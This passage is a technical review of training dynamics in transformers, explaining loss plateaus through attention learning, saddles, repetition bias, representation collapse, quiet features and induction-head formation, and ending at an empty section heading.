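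Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that the order can decide whether a model learns at all. Their transformer has one attention head and a linear output layer, and must recognise whether a string contains a particular symbol. It is not told which symbol, so it has to learn this from labelled examples. They compared several training schedules:

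- Training only the attention weights, or only the output weights, can't solve the task for every possible symbol.
- One gradient step on attention, starting from an even pattern, followed by any amount of training on the output weights, also fails for some symbols.
- One step on the output weights, then one step on attention, then further training of the output weights succeeds.

The attention gradient can identify the target symbol only after the output weights start responding to it. A single step with a suitable step size is then enough to learn the attention pattern, so attention is learned late in this task, but not slowly. Han and Ghoshdastidar also tried the successful schedule on other language-recognition, regression and in-context learning tasks, and in most cases it did better than other ways of training the layers separately.

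The matrix-completion experiment is the best evidence that attention can also be slow to learn by itself, because the plateau remained when the other components were complete. Whether starting the other components early would help on a given task depends on which is longer, the wait for those components or the time attention itself takes to learn. In the equations for T = 512 and d = 64, waiting for the matrix accounts for about nine-tenths of the plateau, even though supplying the attention pattern removes all of it.

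### Attention patterns, saddles and dependent heads

The attention account is compatible with the earlier explanations. A head affects the loss through the product of its attention and what it does with the tokens it reads, so weakness in either factor can slow learning of the other. The same multiplication creates saddles and makes heads depend on each other. The attention account adds a reason for the attention factor to start out weak, and predicts that longer contexts will weaken it further.

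In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) connect sparse attention to a sequence of saddles. They trained one-layer, three-head transformers on sequences in which the next token depended on the previous 12. They split these 12 positions into three groups of four and made some groups more important than others.

All three heads first learned to attend to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Each new pattern ended a stage of training. The researchers proved that, in a simplified regression model, heads with almost identical starting weights first converge on the same pattern, and that one can then leave it while the others adjust.

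Smaller initial attention weights slowed learning, as the saddle account predicts. When the weights started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and learned only the most important pattern. The model of Zucchet and colleagues also starts at zero but still learns, because it has only one pattern to find and no identical heads to separate.

In this task, all the heads learn the same pattern first, which also complicates the idea that extra heads help by searching independently. Extra heads might still help later in a different way, when at least one has to move away from the shared pattern.

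The number of stages depends on more than the number of patterns. When Yüksel and colleagues made the three groups equally important, the model learned one group first and the other two together. Varre and colleagues found only one intermediate plateau on their trigram task when they added MLPs to the transformer, because a single head learned to read from both earlier positions at once.

Changing the optimizer can also remove the stages. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear attention under an idealised spectral optimizer, which adjusts a weight matrix by equal amounts in all the directions of its gradient. Under this optimizer, the heads learn at the same time instead of one after another. The model and the attention patterns it needs are the same as under ordinary gradient descent, so the patterns alone can't explain why the heads learn in stages there.

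## Are repetitive outputs and near-parallel hidden states causes or symptoms?

While a transformer is still learning where to attend, it often outputs the same few tokens repeatedly, which Gopalani and Hu call repetition bias. They also found that hidden states at different positions become nearly parallel, which they call representation collapse. Both could help cause the plateau, since a model that treats all positions alike can't give each one its own answer, or they could be by-products of whatever keeps the loss flat.

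### Measuring repetition and collapse

The repetition frequency ρ is the share of neighbouring output tokens that are equal. For n outputs:

ρ = (number of positions where yᵢ = yᵢ₊₁) / (n − 1)

This measure misses a model that alternates between two tokens, so Gopalani and Hu also computed the entropy of the output tokens. If pᵥ is the share of outputs equal to token v, the entropy is

H = Σᵥ pᵥ ln(1/pᵥ)

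A low entropy means that a few tokens make up most of the output. For 16 outputs, the measures give:

| Outputs | Repetition frequency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The same token every time | 1 | 0 |
| Two tokens in alternation | 0 | 0.69 |
| 16 different tokens | 0 | 2.77 |

The measure of collapse is the cosine similarity between the hidden states at two positions:

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) = hᵢ·hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

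It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for independent random vectors with many coordinates.

On the moving-window sum, the correct answers have a repetition frequency of only about 0.06. The repetition frequency of the model's outputs starts low and reaches about 0.8 within about 50 steps. The average similarity between hidden states at the output positions also rises quickly, to about 0.95. The average excludes the first output, which the model soon learns to copy and whose hidden state doesn't become parallel to the others.

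Repetitive outputs and near-parallel hidden states are absent at initialisation, so training must produce them. Both begin to decline during the plateau, as attention to the correct inputs grows, so the later drop in the loss can't be what starts their decline. But they could still be either causes or symptoms of the plateau, because a cause would also have to weaken before the loss could fall.

### A weak preference can produce strong repetition

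A slight preference for certain tokens is enough to produce a repetition frequency of 0.8, because Gopalani and Hu generated the outputs by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Of the 256 possible pairs of inputs, 16 add up to 0 modulo 17, and 15 add up to each of the other answers. A model that had learned only these frequencies would give 0 a probability of 6.25% and every other answer 5.86%, so greedy decoding would produce only zeros.

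Gopalani and Hu don't say whether 0 was the token that their model repeated. A similarly small preference for another token would barely raise the loss, so the repeated token could also be arbitrary. Either way, one would expect repetition from a model that makes nearly the same uncertain prediction at every position.

The repeated tokens can't prolong the plateau directly. The model generates its own sequences only when researchers test it. During training, it predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, so its repetitions never enter the data it learns from. If anything about the repetition delays learning, it must be the hidden states or predictions that produce it.

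### How attention could make hidden states parallel

As an illustration, suppose that a head averages evenly over all tokens so far, and that their vectors are independent, equally long and have no common direction. If position i comes before position j, the average at j includes everything in the average at i. The cosine similarity between the two averages is

√(i/j)

For positions 24 and 25, the formula gives a similarity of about 0.98. On the moving-window sum, the model predicts the outputs after the first from positions 18 to 32, and the average similarity over all pairs of these positions is about 0.90. Uniform attention could therefore make positions look alike just because they attend to almost the same tokens.

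The residual stream also contains each token's own vector, which keeps positions apart. If that vector has length 1 and attention adds a vector of length s that is the same at every position, the similarity is

s² / (1 + s²)

A similarity of 0.95 requires s to be about 4.4, so the shared part has to become much larger than the individual part.

Gopalani and Hu's measurements fit this picture. Hidden states measured just after the attention layer quickly approached a similarity of 1 and grew rapidly in length. Those measured just before it did not become parallel, and their length stayed almost constant. The collapse therefore arises at the attention layer. It may be absent at initialisation because the layer's output is still too small to outweigh the tokens' own vectors.

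Uniform averaging does not literally describe this model, though, because it uses linear attention. Gopalani and Hu also did not test what the shared part contained. In their models with several layers, the collapse was milder in the early layers and nearly complete by the last.

### Repetition without a plateau, and a plateau without repetition

Gopalani and Hu also trained a transformer on an all-repeats task, in which every output is a copy of the first input. A single gradient step raised the average similarity between hidden states to about 0.5. The model soon repeated its first output at more than 90% of positions, even when that output was wrong. The accuracy stalled briefly, but the loss had no noticeable plateau. Repetition and similar hidden states therefore don't always cause a loss plateau.

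This is weak evidence about other tasks, because repetition is the right answer here and the model never has to stop repeating tokens. A better test is a variant in which the first eight outputs are copies of the first input and the last eight are that input plus 1, modulo 17. Only half the positions in a correct answer match its first token, but early in training the model output the same token almost everywhere. It then had to stop repeating that token to get the other half right, and the loss still showed no plateau. A version with four blocks of four outputs gave similar results.

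A model can therefore leave a repetitive state quickly when the correction is easy. In these variants, it only has to add a number that depends on the position, without any further information from the input. On the moving-window sum, it has to find different inputs for each output. The comparison suggests that this search causes the delay, although collapse could still make the search slower.

In the prefix-sum task, the loss plateaued even though the model's frequency of neighbouring repeats did not rise significantly at any point. Each output in this task is the running total of the inputs so far, modulo 17. The inputs are never 0, so two neighbouring totals are never equal. During the plateau, the average similarity between hidden states rose to 0.8. The model also kept using a few tokens, so its outputs had far lower entropy than the correct answers.

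This result also counts against the idea that the model learns repetition from its training data and amplifies it, since the correct outputs contain no neighbouring repeats. The model can read the current total directly, so it may instead learn early that the next total must differ from it. Greedy decoding would then switch among a few high-probability tokens.

When the model learned to reorder tokens by a given permutation, repetition ended before the plateau did. Its frequency had fallen by step 100, before the model reached a partial solution with the right tokens in the wrong order. On the simpler tasks of reversing or copying the input, repetition and collapse were milder than on the moving-window sum, and the plateau was shorter. This pattern would appear if collapse prolonged the plateau, but also if harder tasks caused both more collapse and a longer plateau.

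### Attention controls the collapse

The experiments that changed attention on the moving-window sum also changed the hidden states. When Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by multiplying the correct attention weights by 10 from the start, the similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6 instead of 0.95, and only very briefly. When they introduced the factor later, the similarity fell immediately, and then repetition decreased and the loss dropped. Factors below 1 prolonged the plateau, the hidden-state collapse and the repetition.

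Supplying the trained attention pattern, which had removed the plateau, also removed most of the collapse. Supplying the MLP or the output layer removed neither:

| Parts supplied from a trained model | Collapse |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, queries and keys | Mild, with similarity up to about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and the whole attention layer | Almost none, with similarity up to about 0.15 |
| MLP | Yes |
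| Embeddings and the final output layer | Yes |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that the value and output matrices also contribute to the collapse.

These interventions are good evidence that poor attention causes the collapse, but they don't rule out the collapse having an effect of its own. Poor attention might delay learning partly by making hidden states parallel, or it might cause the two separately. Parallel hidden states could plausibly delay learning through layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state before it enters the MLP. If the shared part is 4.4 times as long as the individual part, this rescaling makes the individual part about 4.5 times smaller than it would be alone. The MLP would then receive a weaker signal for telling positions apart.

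To test this, researchers would have to reduce the collapse without changing attention. Gopalani and Hu do not report such an experiment, and neither does *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which studies a related collapse in language models. Researchers could subtract the shared part of the hidden states just after the attention layer and see whether the loss drops earlier. As a control, they could remove an equally large part in a random direction. Subtraction would also alter the gradient that reaches the attention layer, so they would need to check whether the attention pattern developed at its usual pace.

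### Rank collapse in deep transformers

Parallel hidden states do obstruct learning in another setting. In a deep transformer with softmax attention, the hidden states at different positions can become almost identical before training begins, which is called rank collapse. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) traces it to attention layers that attend uniformly and so give every position the same output. According to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), earlier work found nearly identical representations after only 12 layers.

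Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that rank collapse makes the gradients of the queries and keys vanish at initialisation. In the extreme case, where every position gives a head the same information, changing where the head attends doesn't affect the loss, so there is no gradient to improve the attention pattern.

The collapse on the moving-window sum differs in that it appears in a one-layer model, with or without softmax, and only after training has begun. The obstruction Noci and colleagues found also doesn't apply here. The model's only attention head reads the hidden states from before the attention layer, which have not collapsed, so attending to one position instead of another can still help.

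In models with more than one layer, later heads read hidden states that earlier layers have made more alike. This collapse could slow the learning of attention, which would prolong the collapse. This feedback may matter in language models, but it can't be necessary for a plateau, because the one-layer model's loss plateaus without it.

Known remedies for rank collapse suggest a way to test for feedback. Noci and colleagues scale down each layer's contribution to the residual stream according to the network's depth. *Transformers Get Stable* also recommends dropout, which sets random values to zero during training. Applying such a remedy to a model with several layers would show whether reducing collapse shortens its plateau, although the scaling would also weaken attention's useful output.

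Gopalani and Hu distinguish their finding from another effect called representation collapse. When a trained model processes two sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, its final hidden states for the two become identical as the sequences get longer. This effect limits what a trained model can distinguish and is unrelated to any stage of training.

### Early training of Pythia and OLMo-2

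To test whether language models go through a similar stage, Gopalani and Hu gave early checkpoints 100 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset. They had each checkpoint generate eight tokens per question, then compared the hidden states used to predict those tokens.

In Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 at initialisation and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. For many questions, the models wrote the same token every time, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, another open language model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, to about 0.43 at step 600.

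Repetition might have caused some of this similarity. A model that outputs eight line breaks also receives line breaks as input, and identical inputs tend to produce similar hidden states. Gopalani and Hu therefore repeated the measurement with tokens sampled from the model's predictions instead of always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). The results were similar, so the loop created by greedy decoding is probably not the main cause.

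Li and colleagues found another sign of early collapse in OLMo-2 and in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They collected the last-token hidden states from thousands of texts and calculated their effective rank, which indicates how many directions the states vary along. The effective rank fell rapidly at the start of training, while the learning rate was still increasing, then rose again.

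Effective rank and cosine similarity measure different things, however. Li and colleagues measured effective rank across different texts, whereas Gopalani and Hu measured cosine similarity between positions in the same output. Li and colleagues' definition of effective rank assumes that the average hidden state has been subtracted, so a large shared component raises cosine similarity but does not affect effective rank. The two results therefore don't measure the same collapse, though together they suggest that early hidden states lack variety in more than one respect.

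### Learning token frequencies first

A simpler explanation for the early repetition in language models is that they learn how common each token is before they learn to use the context. A model that predicts the same frequencies everywhere can do so with similar hidden states at every position, and greedy decoding makes it repeat the most common token.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed five runs of a model with 124 million parameters and found this progression in its outputs:

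| Training step | Generated text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Random tokens |
| 100 | "the", commas and full stops make up 99.8% of the tokens |
| 1,000 | 86.5% of completions contain "of the first" |
| 10,000 | Mostly coherent, but 10.8% of completions repeat a three-word phrase at least three times |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7% of completions still do so |

The models' predictions were closest to overall token frequencies around step 1,000, then to predictions based on pairs of tokens, and then to those based on longer sequences. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that four language models went through an early stage of predicting token frequencies. This stage was especially pronounced in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, so it does not seem to depend on transformer attention.

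Li and colleagues used a toy model to show that the early loss of variety doesn't require attention either. In their model, a linear layer produces hidden states and an output matrix turns them into predictions. They proved that, under gradient descent, each direction in the hidden states grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, so the gap between strong and weak directions widens. The initial phase occurred even when all tokens were equally common. The basic training process can therefore produce such a phase, but the model is too simple to show what causes it in a transformer. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

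The frequency explanation and the attention explanation are compatible, because a model that doesn't yet attend to the right tokens has little to base its predictions on except overall frequencies. On the moving-window sum, collapse would then be a symptom of predictions that ignore the relevant inputs, and it would disappear as attention improved.

The repetition that remains late in training is a different problem from the repetition bias of the first few hundred steps, and researchers have studied it separately. Repetition in the training text differs from both because it helps induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that small models developed stronger induction heads when more of their training texts contained repeated pairs of tokens, but that this had no significant effect on when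 the heads began to form.

### Does the collapse end when a circuit forms?

The analogy with the moving-window sum, where both the collapse and the plateau end as attention improves, would be stronger if the collapse in language models ended when induction heads formed. Gopalani and Hu did not compare the timing of these two events, and timings from other studies are too imprecise to show whether they coincide.

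In OLMo-2 7B, most of the fall in similarity between hidden states took place between steps 150 and 600. Induction heads could have begun to form during the same period. Aoyama and colleagues provide a formula that uses batch size and sequence length to estimate when this happens. OLMo-2 7B trains on about four million tokens per step, which puts the estimate near step 250. This is an extrapolation, because the models used to derive the formula trained on at most about two million tokens per step.

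In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the induction circuit in OLMo 1B, an earlier and smaller model, first met his criterion much later, at step 11,000, or 23 billion training tokens. His criterion requires a head to attend at least 50 times as much to the correct token as to others, whereas Aoyama and colleagues look for the first rise in attention. If OLMo-2 7B resembles OLMo 1B, the collapse ends no earlier than when induction heads start to develop, and well before they are strongly selective.

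Xu also measured how many directions each head's output occupied across 2,000 different sequences. In every induction head he sampled, this number was already elevated by the time the head met the criterion. The result fits the idea that hidden states become more varied before or while a circuit forms. However, he measured only single heads and differences between sequences, and the checkpoints were far apart.

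Several things change at around the same time in Pythia's training, so the fact that two changes coincide is weak evidence that one causes the other. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in seven Pythia models. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia's output matrix, which turns hidden states into predictions, reorganises between steps 512 and about 1,600. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that in-context learning in Pythia 12B seems to emerge at the same step that an early phase of fitting single-token and token-pair frequencies ends.

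The collapse may end because the model moves from using single-token frequencies to using token-pair frequencies, without forming any new attention circuit. To predict which token usually follows the current one, a model only needs information already present at that position. Its hidden states would then differ whenever the current tokens differ. The outputs could still be repetitive, but they would repeat phrases instead of a single token.

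The runs of Chang and colleagues support this order. Their batches of 256 sequences of 128 tokens fall within the formula's range, and at that size induction heads should begin to form near step 3,600. The models had already moved from single tokens to short phrases by step 1,000. OLMo-2 7B also kept producing repetitive text after its hidden states had diversified. Their similarity had fallen to 0.43 by step 600, but Li and colleagues show examples of repetitive text from step 1,000. The prompts differed between the two studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

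Repetitive or incorrect outputs can also persist because the output matrix does not yet use information that the hidden states already contain. He et al. gave Pythia-1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". At step 1,000, the model preferred the incorrect "is" to "are". When they combined the same hidden state with the output matrix from the end of training, the preference reversed, so the hidden state already contained the information about the plural.

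They then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate made the outputs reflect the information in the hidden states sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They did not measure repetition, and they trained each model only once. But researchers could use this method to find out how much of the early repetition comes from the output matrix, if they also tracked the similarity between positions and the formation of induction heads in the same runs.

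## What is being learned while the loss is flat?

During a plateau, gradient descent might move at random among useless weight settings until it lands on one that works, in which case the model is no closer to the solution at the end of the plateau than at the start. Or it might approach the solution steadily, in ways that barely affect the loss until the last parts are in place. On the moving-window sum task, attention to the correct inputs rises before the loss drops, which is evidence for steady progress, but only on that task.

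### Finding a few numbers among many

Sparse parity seems solvable only by luck. The input is n random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The positions of those k numbers stay the same throughout training but are not given to the model. As in the matrix task, a model that uses all but one of the relevant numbers does no better than guessing. For n = 31 and k = 4, there are 31,465 possible sets of positions.

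Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that ordinary training solves the task anyway. The loss stayed at the level of guessing and then fell abruptly. The waiting times did not fit a random search:

- A random search has the same chance of success at every step, so about one run in ten should finish within a tenth of the average time. There were no such lucky early runs.
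- The waiting time depended on the initial weights, which a search driven by random batches would soon forget.
- The waiting time grew with k. A blind search through all possible sets of positions would take equally long for any k.

The gradient shows how a network can do better than search. Take a ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and let all its weights start at the same size. While the network's output is small, the gradient for weight i is proportional to

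E[y · xᵢ · 1(neuron active)]

where y is the label and the last factor is 1 if the neuron's output is above zero and 0 otherwise. If position i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that number and leaves a product of k − 1 numbers. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 numbers. Both products have a slight correlation with the neuron's activity, but the shorter one has a stronger correlation. For odd n and even k, the gradients at relevant positions are larger by a factor of (n − k)/(k − 1). With n = 31 and k = 4, the average is about 0.0025 at relevant positions and 0.0003 elsewhere.

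This difference is so small that it takes an average over about 100,000 examples to bring the sampling noise down to the same size. But the difference favours the same positions at every step, so it accumulates while the noise largely cancels out. Barak and colleagues call it a Fourier gap and argue that gradient descent gradually amplifies it.

A simpler network shows why the loss hides this growth. Suppose the network multiplies k weighted sums, each over a separate group of positions that contains one relevant number. If the relevant number has a share s of the squared weights in every group, the lowest squared error that the network can reach by rescaling its output is 1 − sᵏ. For k = 4:

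| Share of the squared weights on the relevant number | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9999 |
| 30% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.34 |

The share can rise from 10% to 50% while the error falls by only 6%. For networks of this kind, Barak and colleagues proved that getting slightly above chance takes much longer than going from there to near-perfect accuracy. In their experiments, a progress measure calculated from the weights also improved continuously while accuracy was still flat.

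Together, the waiting times and the gradient are strong evidence against random search on this task. Luck still plays a part, because the initial weights affect how long training takes. The results for transformers were less robust than those for simpler networks.

### Intermediate results before the loss falls

Most of the evidence that transformers make progress the loss doesn't show comes from their hidden states. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as binary addition and finding the stretch of a sequence with the largest sum. On six of the tasks, the loss was flat or fell slowly at first and then dropped quickly.

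The flat stretch in Naidu and colleagues' main results is over compute budgets, not training steps. Each point on the curve is the best of many models trained separately with the same amount of computation. The learning-rate schedule is stretched to fit each budget, so a model with a small budget is not an early snapshot of a model with a larger one. They also followed individual runs and found the same shape over training steps, and only those runs show a loss plateau in the usual sense.

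The researchers looked for intermediate results with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a particular quantity from a model's hidden states. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples that the model had not seen and compared it with a probe on a model with random weights. In both kinds of experiment, some intermediate results, which the researchers call quiet features, became readable before the loss fell. In the addition task, for example, the hidden states at early output positions already contained information about the carry. When the task was to find the stretch with the largest sum, they contained information about whether the previous number was negative. The largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number, which is harder to compute, became readable only when the loss dropped or later.

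Binary addition shows why a model can learn such a feature without lowering the loss. Each output bit except the last is the parity of the two input bits at that position and the carry, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1. A correct carry therefore doesn't lower the loss until the model also uses both input bits.

Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these features. If a probe computes w·x + b from a hidden state x, the smallest change that leaves it undecided is

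x\* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²) w

They made this change at every position and compared the accuracy with the result of removing a random direction:

| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0 |
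| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −93 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Points waiting for a visit | −44 |

(Breadth-first search visits the points of a network in order of their distance from a starting point.)

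The carry clearly matters, but the results for the next bit vary too much between input sizes to support a general conclusion. Naidu and colleagues conclude that individual quiet features are causally necessary for the task. But this evidence, like the effect of removing a head from a trained model, doesn't show that a feature's early appearance caused the loss to drop. For many features, the probes also became less accurate after the drop, so the early version may differ from the one the model ends up using. A stronger test would be to remove the carry direction throughout the plateau and see whether the drop came later.

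The probes may also detect something simpler than a carry. Two input bits of 1 at the previous position always produce a carry, and two 0s never do, so a probe using only those bits can predict the carry with 75% accuracy. Above-baseline accuracy during the plateau may mean only that the model has begun to read the right inputs.

It is also unclear why a model learns a feature that doesn't lower the loss. The researchers suggest that large models have enough spare capacity to learn such features in the background, but capacity alone doesn't produce a gradient. The feature may lower the loss by a tiny amount, as the relevant weights do in sparse parity, or it may be a by-product of something else. The last output bit is itself a carry, so the loss directly rewards computing one there. But the probes generally found carries at early positions first, so this reward probably isn't the whole explanation.

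### Learning the right directions at constant loss

Two preprints from September 2026 examine hidden progress in networks where the correct features are known exactly. Their main experiments use fully connected networks without attention, not transformers.

In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. In one example, the input had 16 coordinates and the target was a smooth function of one coordinate multiplied by another. All the weights started close to zero. The loss was the squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

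Kumar calculated the directions to which the network's output was most sensitive and scored how well they matched the two correct directions. The score is 1 if the network has found both and 0 if its output is completely insensitive to at least one combination of them. Averaged over 50 seeds, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.99 within 200 updates, while the loss stayed near 1. Kumar also froze the hidden neurons at different times and fitted a new output layer to them, with the same limit on its weights each time. The refitted network's error fell from 0.83 to 0.46 over the same 200 updates, so the hidden neurons already supported much better predictions than the network was making.

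The loss stayed flat because the output was small. If the output has an average size of ε, it can change the loss by at most 2ε + ε². An output of size 0.001 can lower the loss by no more than about 0.2%, even if it points in the right direction. Weights near the saddle at zero can therefore turn towards the correct directions long before they are large enough to affect the predictions.

Kumar proved that this happens for certain targets and that the loss later drops, but the proof requires network sizes and initial scales that may be far from those used in practice. The theorem doesn't cover the target in the example. A related result covers SwiGLU, a layer common in language models' MLPs, but doesn't show that the loss eventually drops. The explanation depends on a small output, so it applies less directly to a plateau where the model has already learned a partial solution.

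### Switching a plateau on and off

The other preprint, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026), includes an experiment designed to produce a plateau. It uses an idealised version of the Muon optimizer, in which the step size for each weight matrix doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Near a solution, the steps overshoot and the weights bounce from one side to the other, so the average loss settles at a level set by the step size.

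The network can still improve in directions that have little effect on the loss. In one simple regression model, the main error alternates between +η/2 and −η/2, where η is the step size. Each step multiplies any other error by 1 − 2μ/μ₁, where μ and μ₁ measure how strongly that error and the main error affect the loss. If μ is a thousandth of μ₁, the other error takes about 350 steps to halve, and the change is hard to see in the loss.

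For the intervention, Kumar trained deep ReLU networks with residual connections to imitate another network and froze every layer after the first. The loss oscillated, but in almost all runs its average over successive steps changed by less than 5%. Meanwhile, the score for the least-learned correct direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53. This happened in networks with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers.

The loss fell by 8–14% when the later layers of the eight-layer network also trained, with steps between 1/53 and 1/3.3 the size of the first layer's. Unfreezing these layers partway through training ended the plateau, and freezing them started one. With the slower later-layer training, the first layer kept learning the correct directions after either change.

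The experiment shows that one part of a network can learn useful features that don't lower the loss until other parts adapt. This agrees with the clamping experiments on induction heads, in which supplying several parts of the circuit removed the plateau. But the flat loss also depends on the unusual optimizer. After some initial training of the whole network, Kumar trained the first layer alone with gradient descent or Adam, and the loss fell. The momentum settings and the approximate update used in practical versions of Muon also disrupted the plateau in deep networks. Results for transformers remain limited.

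### Stages in the shape of the loss surface

Unlike probes and alignment scores, the local learning coefficient doesn't require researchers to know which features to look for. It measures how degenerate the loss surface is around the current weights, meaning how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss.

Suppose that the weights are at a minimum, and consider the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With two weights, *a* and *b*, it works out as follows:

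| Loss above the minimum | λ | Volume after ε falls by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1/100 |
| a² | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| a⁴ | 1/4 | About 1/3 |

A lower coefficient λ means a more degenerate surface and, in this sense, a simpler model. The coefficient can distinguish a⁴ from an even flatter surface such as a⁶, but the rank of the Hessian cannot, because the Hessian at the minimum is zero for both.

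To estimate the coefficient, researchers take random steps near the current weights, with a pull back towards them, and measure how much the loss rises on average. Strictly, the coefficient is defined only at a minimum. Near a saddle, some of the sampled weights have a lower loss than the current ones, which can distort the estimate. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports stable estimates throughout training when the samples were kept close enough to the current weights.

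They used the coefficient to divide the training of a two-layer language model into stages, placing each boundary where the coefficient levelled off. These are the stages described earlier, in which previous-token heads form before induction heads. The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, which suggests that the model became simpler in some respect. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect that interactions between heads are involved.

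The method also found stages in a small transformer that learned linear regression from examples in its input. The model first ignored the examples and predicted zero, then learned to use them by step 40,000. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, many layer-normalisation weights shrank to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a change that the ordinary loss would not reveal.

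Singular learning theory, from which the coefficient comes, also offers an explanation of sudden change that needs no gradual progress. It describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights against the data. After n examples, a region of settings with average loss L has a cost of about

nL + λ ln n

and the region with the lowest cost dominates. Suppose that region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A but a coefficient 10 higher. A dominates up to about 9,100 examples, and then B takes over. The switch can be sudden even though nothing in A has been moving towards B.

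Gradient descent, by contrast, follows a path through the weights, and its relation to this theory is still unclear. Hoogland and colleagues present the stages as a correlation and leave causation to future work. In their language model, the heads that later become previous-token and induction heads connect early, which fits gradual progress better than a sudden switch. But a language model's loss falls throughout much of training, so these stages describe hidden changes while the loss is falling, not while it is flat.

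### Do induction heads wait for the right training data?

A random search could also succeed because of a lucky batch. The loss might stay flat until the model happens to train on a few unusually helpful texts, after which it quickly forms an induction head.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such texts in the training data of four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They used influence functions to estimate how slightly increasing the weight of one training sample would affect how strongly a head behaved like an induction head. The calculation included only that head's parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and even meaningless repeated strings. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

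The researchers checked the estimates by retraining the models. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. In-context learning strengthened or weakened along with the heads. Models trained with and without these changes eventually reached similar scores, so the samples affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed.

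Helpful samples were spread evenly over the period studied, rather than clustered around the time when the heads appeared. Chen, Luo and Pan also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential samples from other times. Samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 and 1,900–2,000 all worked better than random ones. When the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the samples in the window, the induction score still rose noticeably, though they don't claim it rose as fast as usual.

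The researchers conclude that induction heads develop through steady accumulation and appear suddenly once the model has trained on enough tokens. The results are good evidence against the idea that the heads depend on a rare text or a special batch, but weaker evidence for gradual accumulation inside the model. Pythia's training data arrive in shuffled order, so repetitive texts should be spread evenly whatever the model is learning. The influence formula also evaluates samples at a fixed set of weights. If the researchers used the same weights for the whole period, the scores measure how useful each text would be to the model with those weights, not how much the model learned from the text when it arrived.

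The 95% experiment has a similar limitation. A Pythia batch contains 1,024 sequences, so about 50 would remain. If those are chosen at random, the gradient is noisier but still points in the same direction on average. Since repetition is common in text, the heads can keep growing whether their earlier growth was gradual or began only shortly before the window.

The fact that the circuit forms faster on more repetitive data doesn't settle the question either, because a stronger signal would shorten the plateau under almost any account in which the gradient builds the circuit. The influence scores also leave out indirect effects. A text that strengthened a previous-token head could help an induction head form later, but this would not count towards the induction head's score.

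A more direct test would remove the influential samples only early in training, long before the induction score begins to rise, and then restore the normal data. If the heads appeared later than usual, the early samples must have contributed to something the score didn't yet measure. If the heads appeared on time, most of the relevant learning probably happens shortly before the score rises. Duplicating the influential samples in the same early period should make the heads appear sooner, and removing the same number of random samples would serve as a control.

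## Can measurements taken during the plateau predict when it ends?

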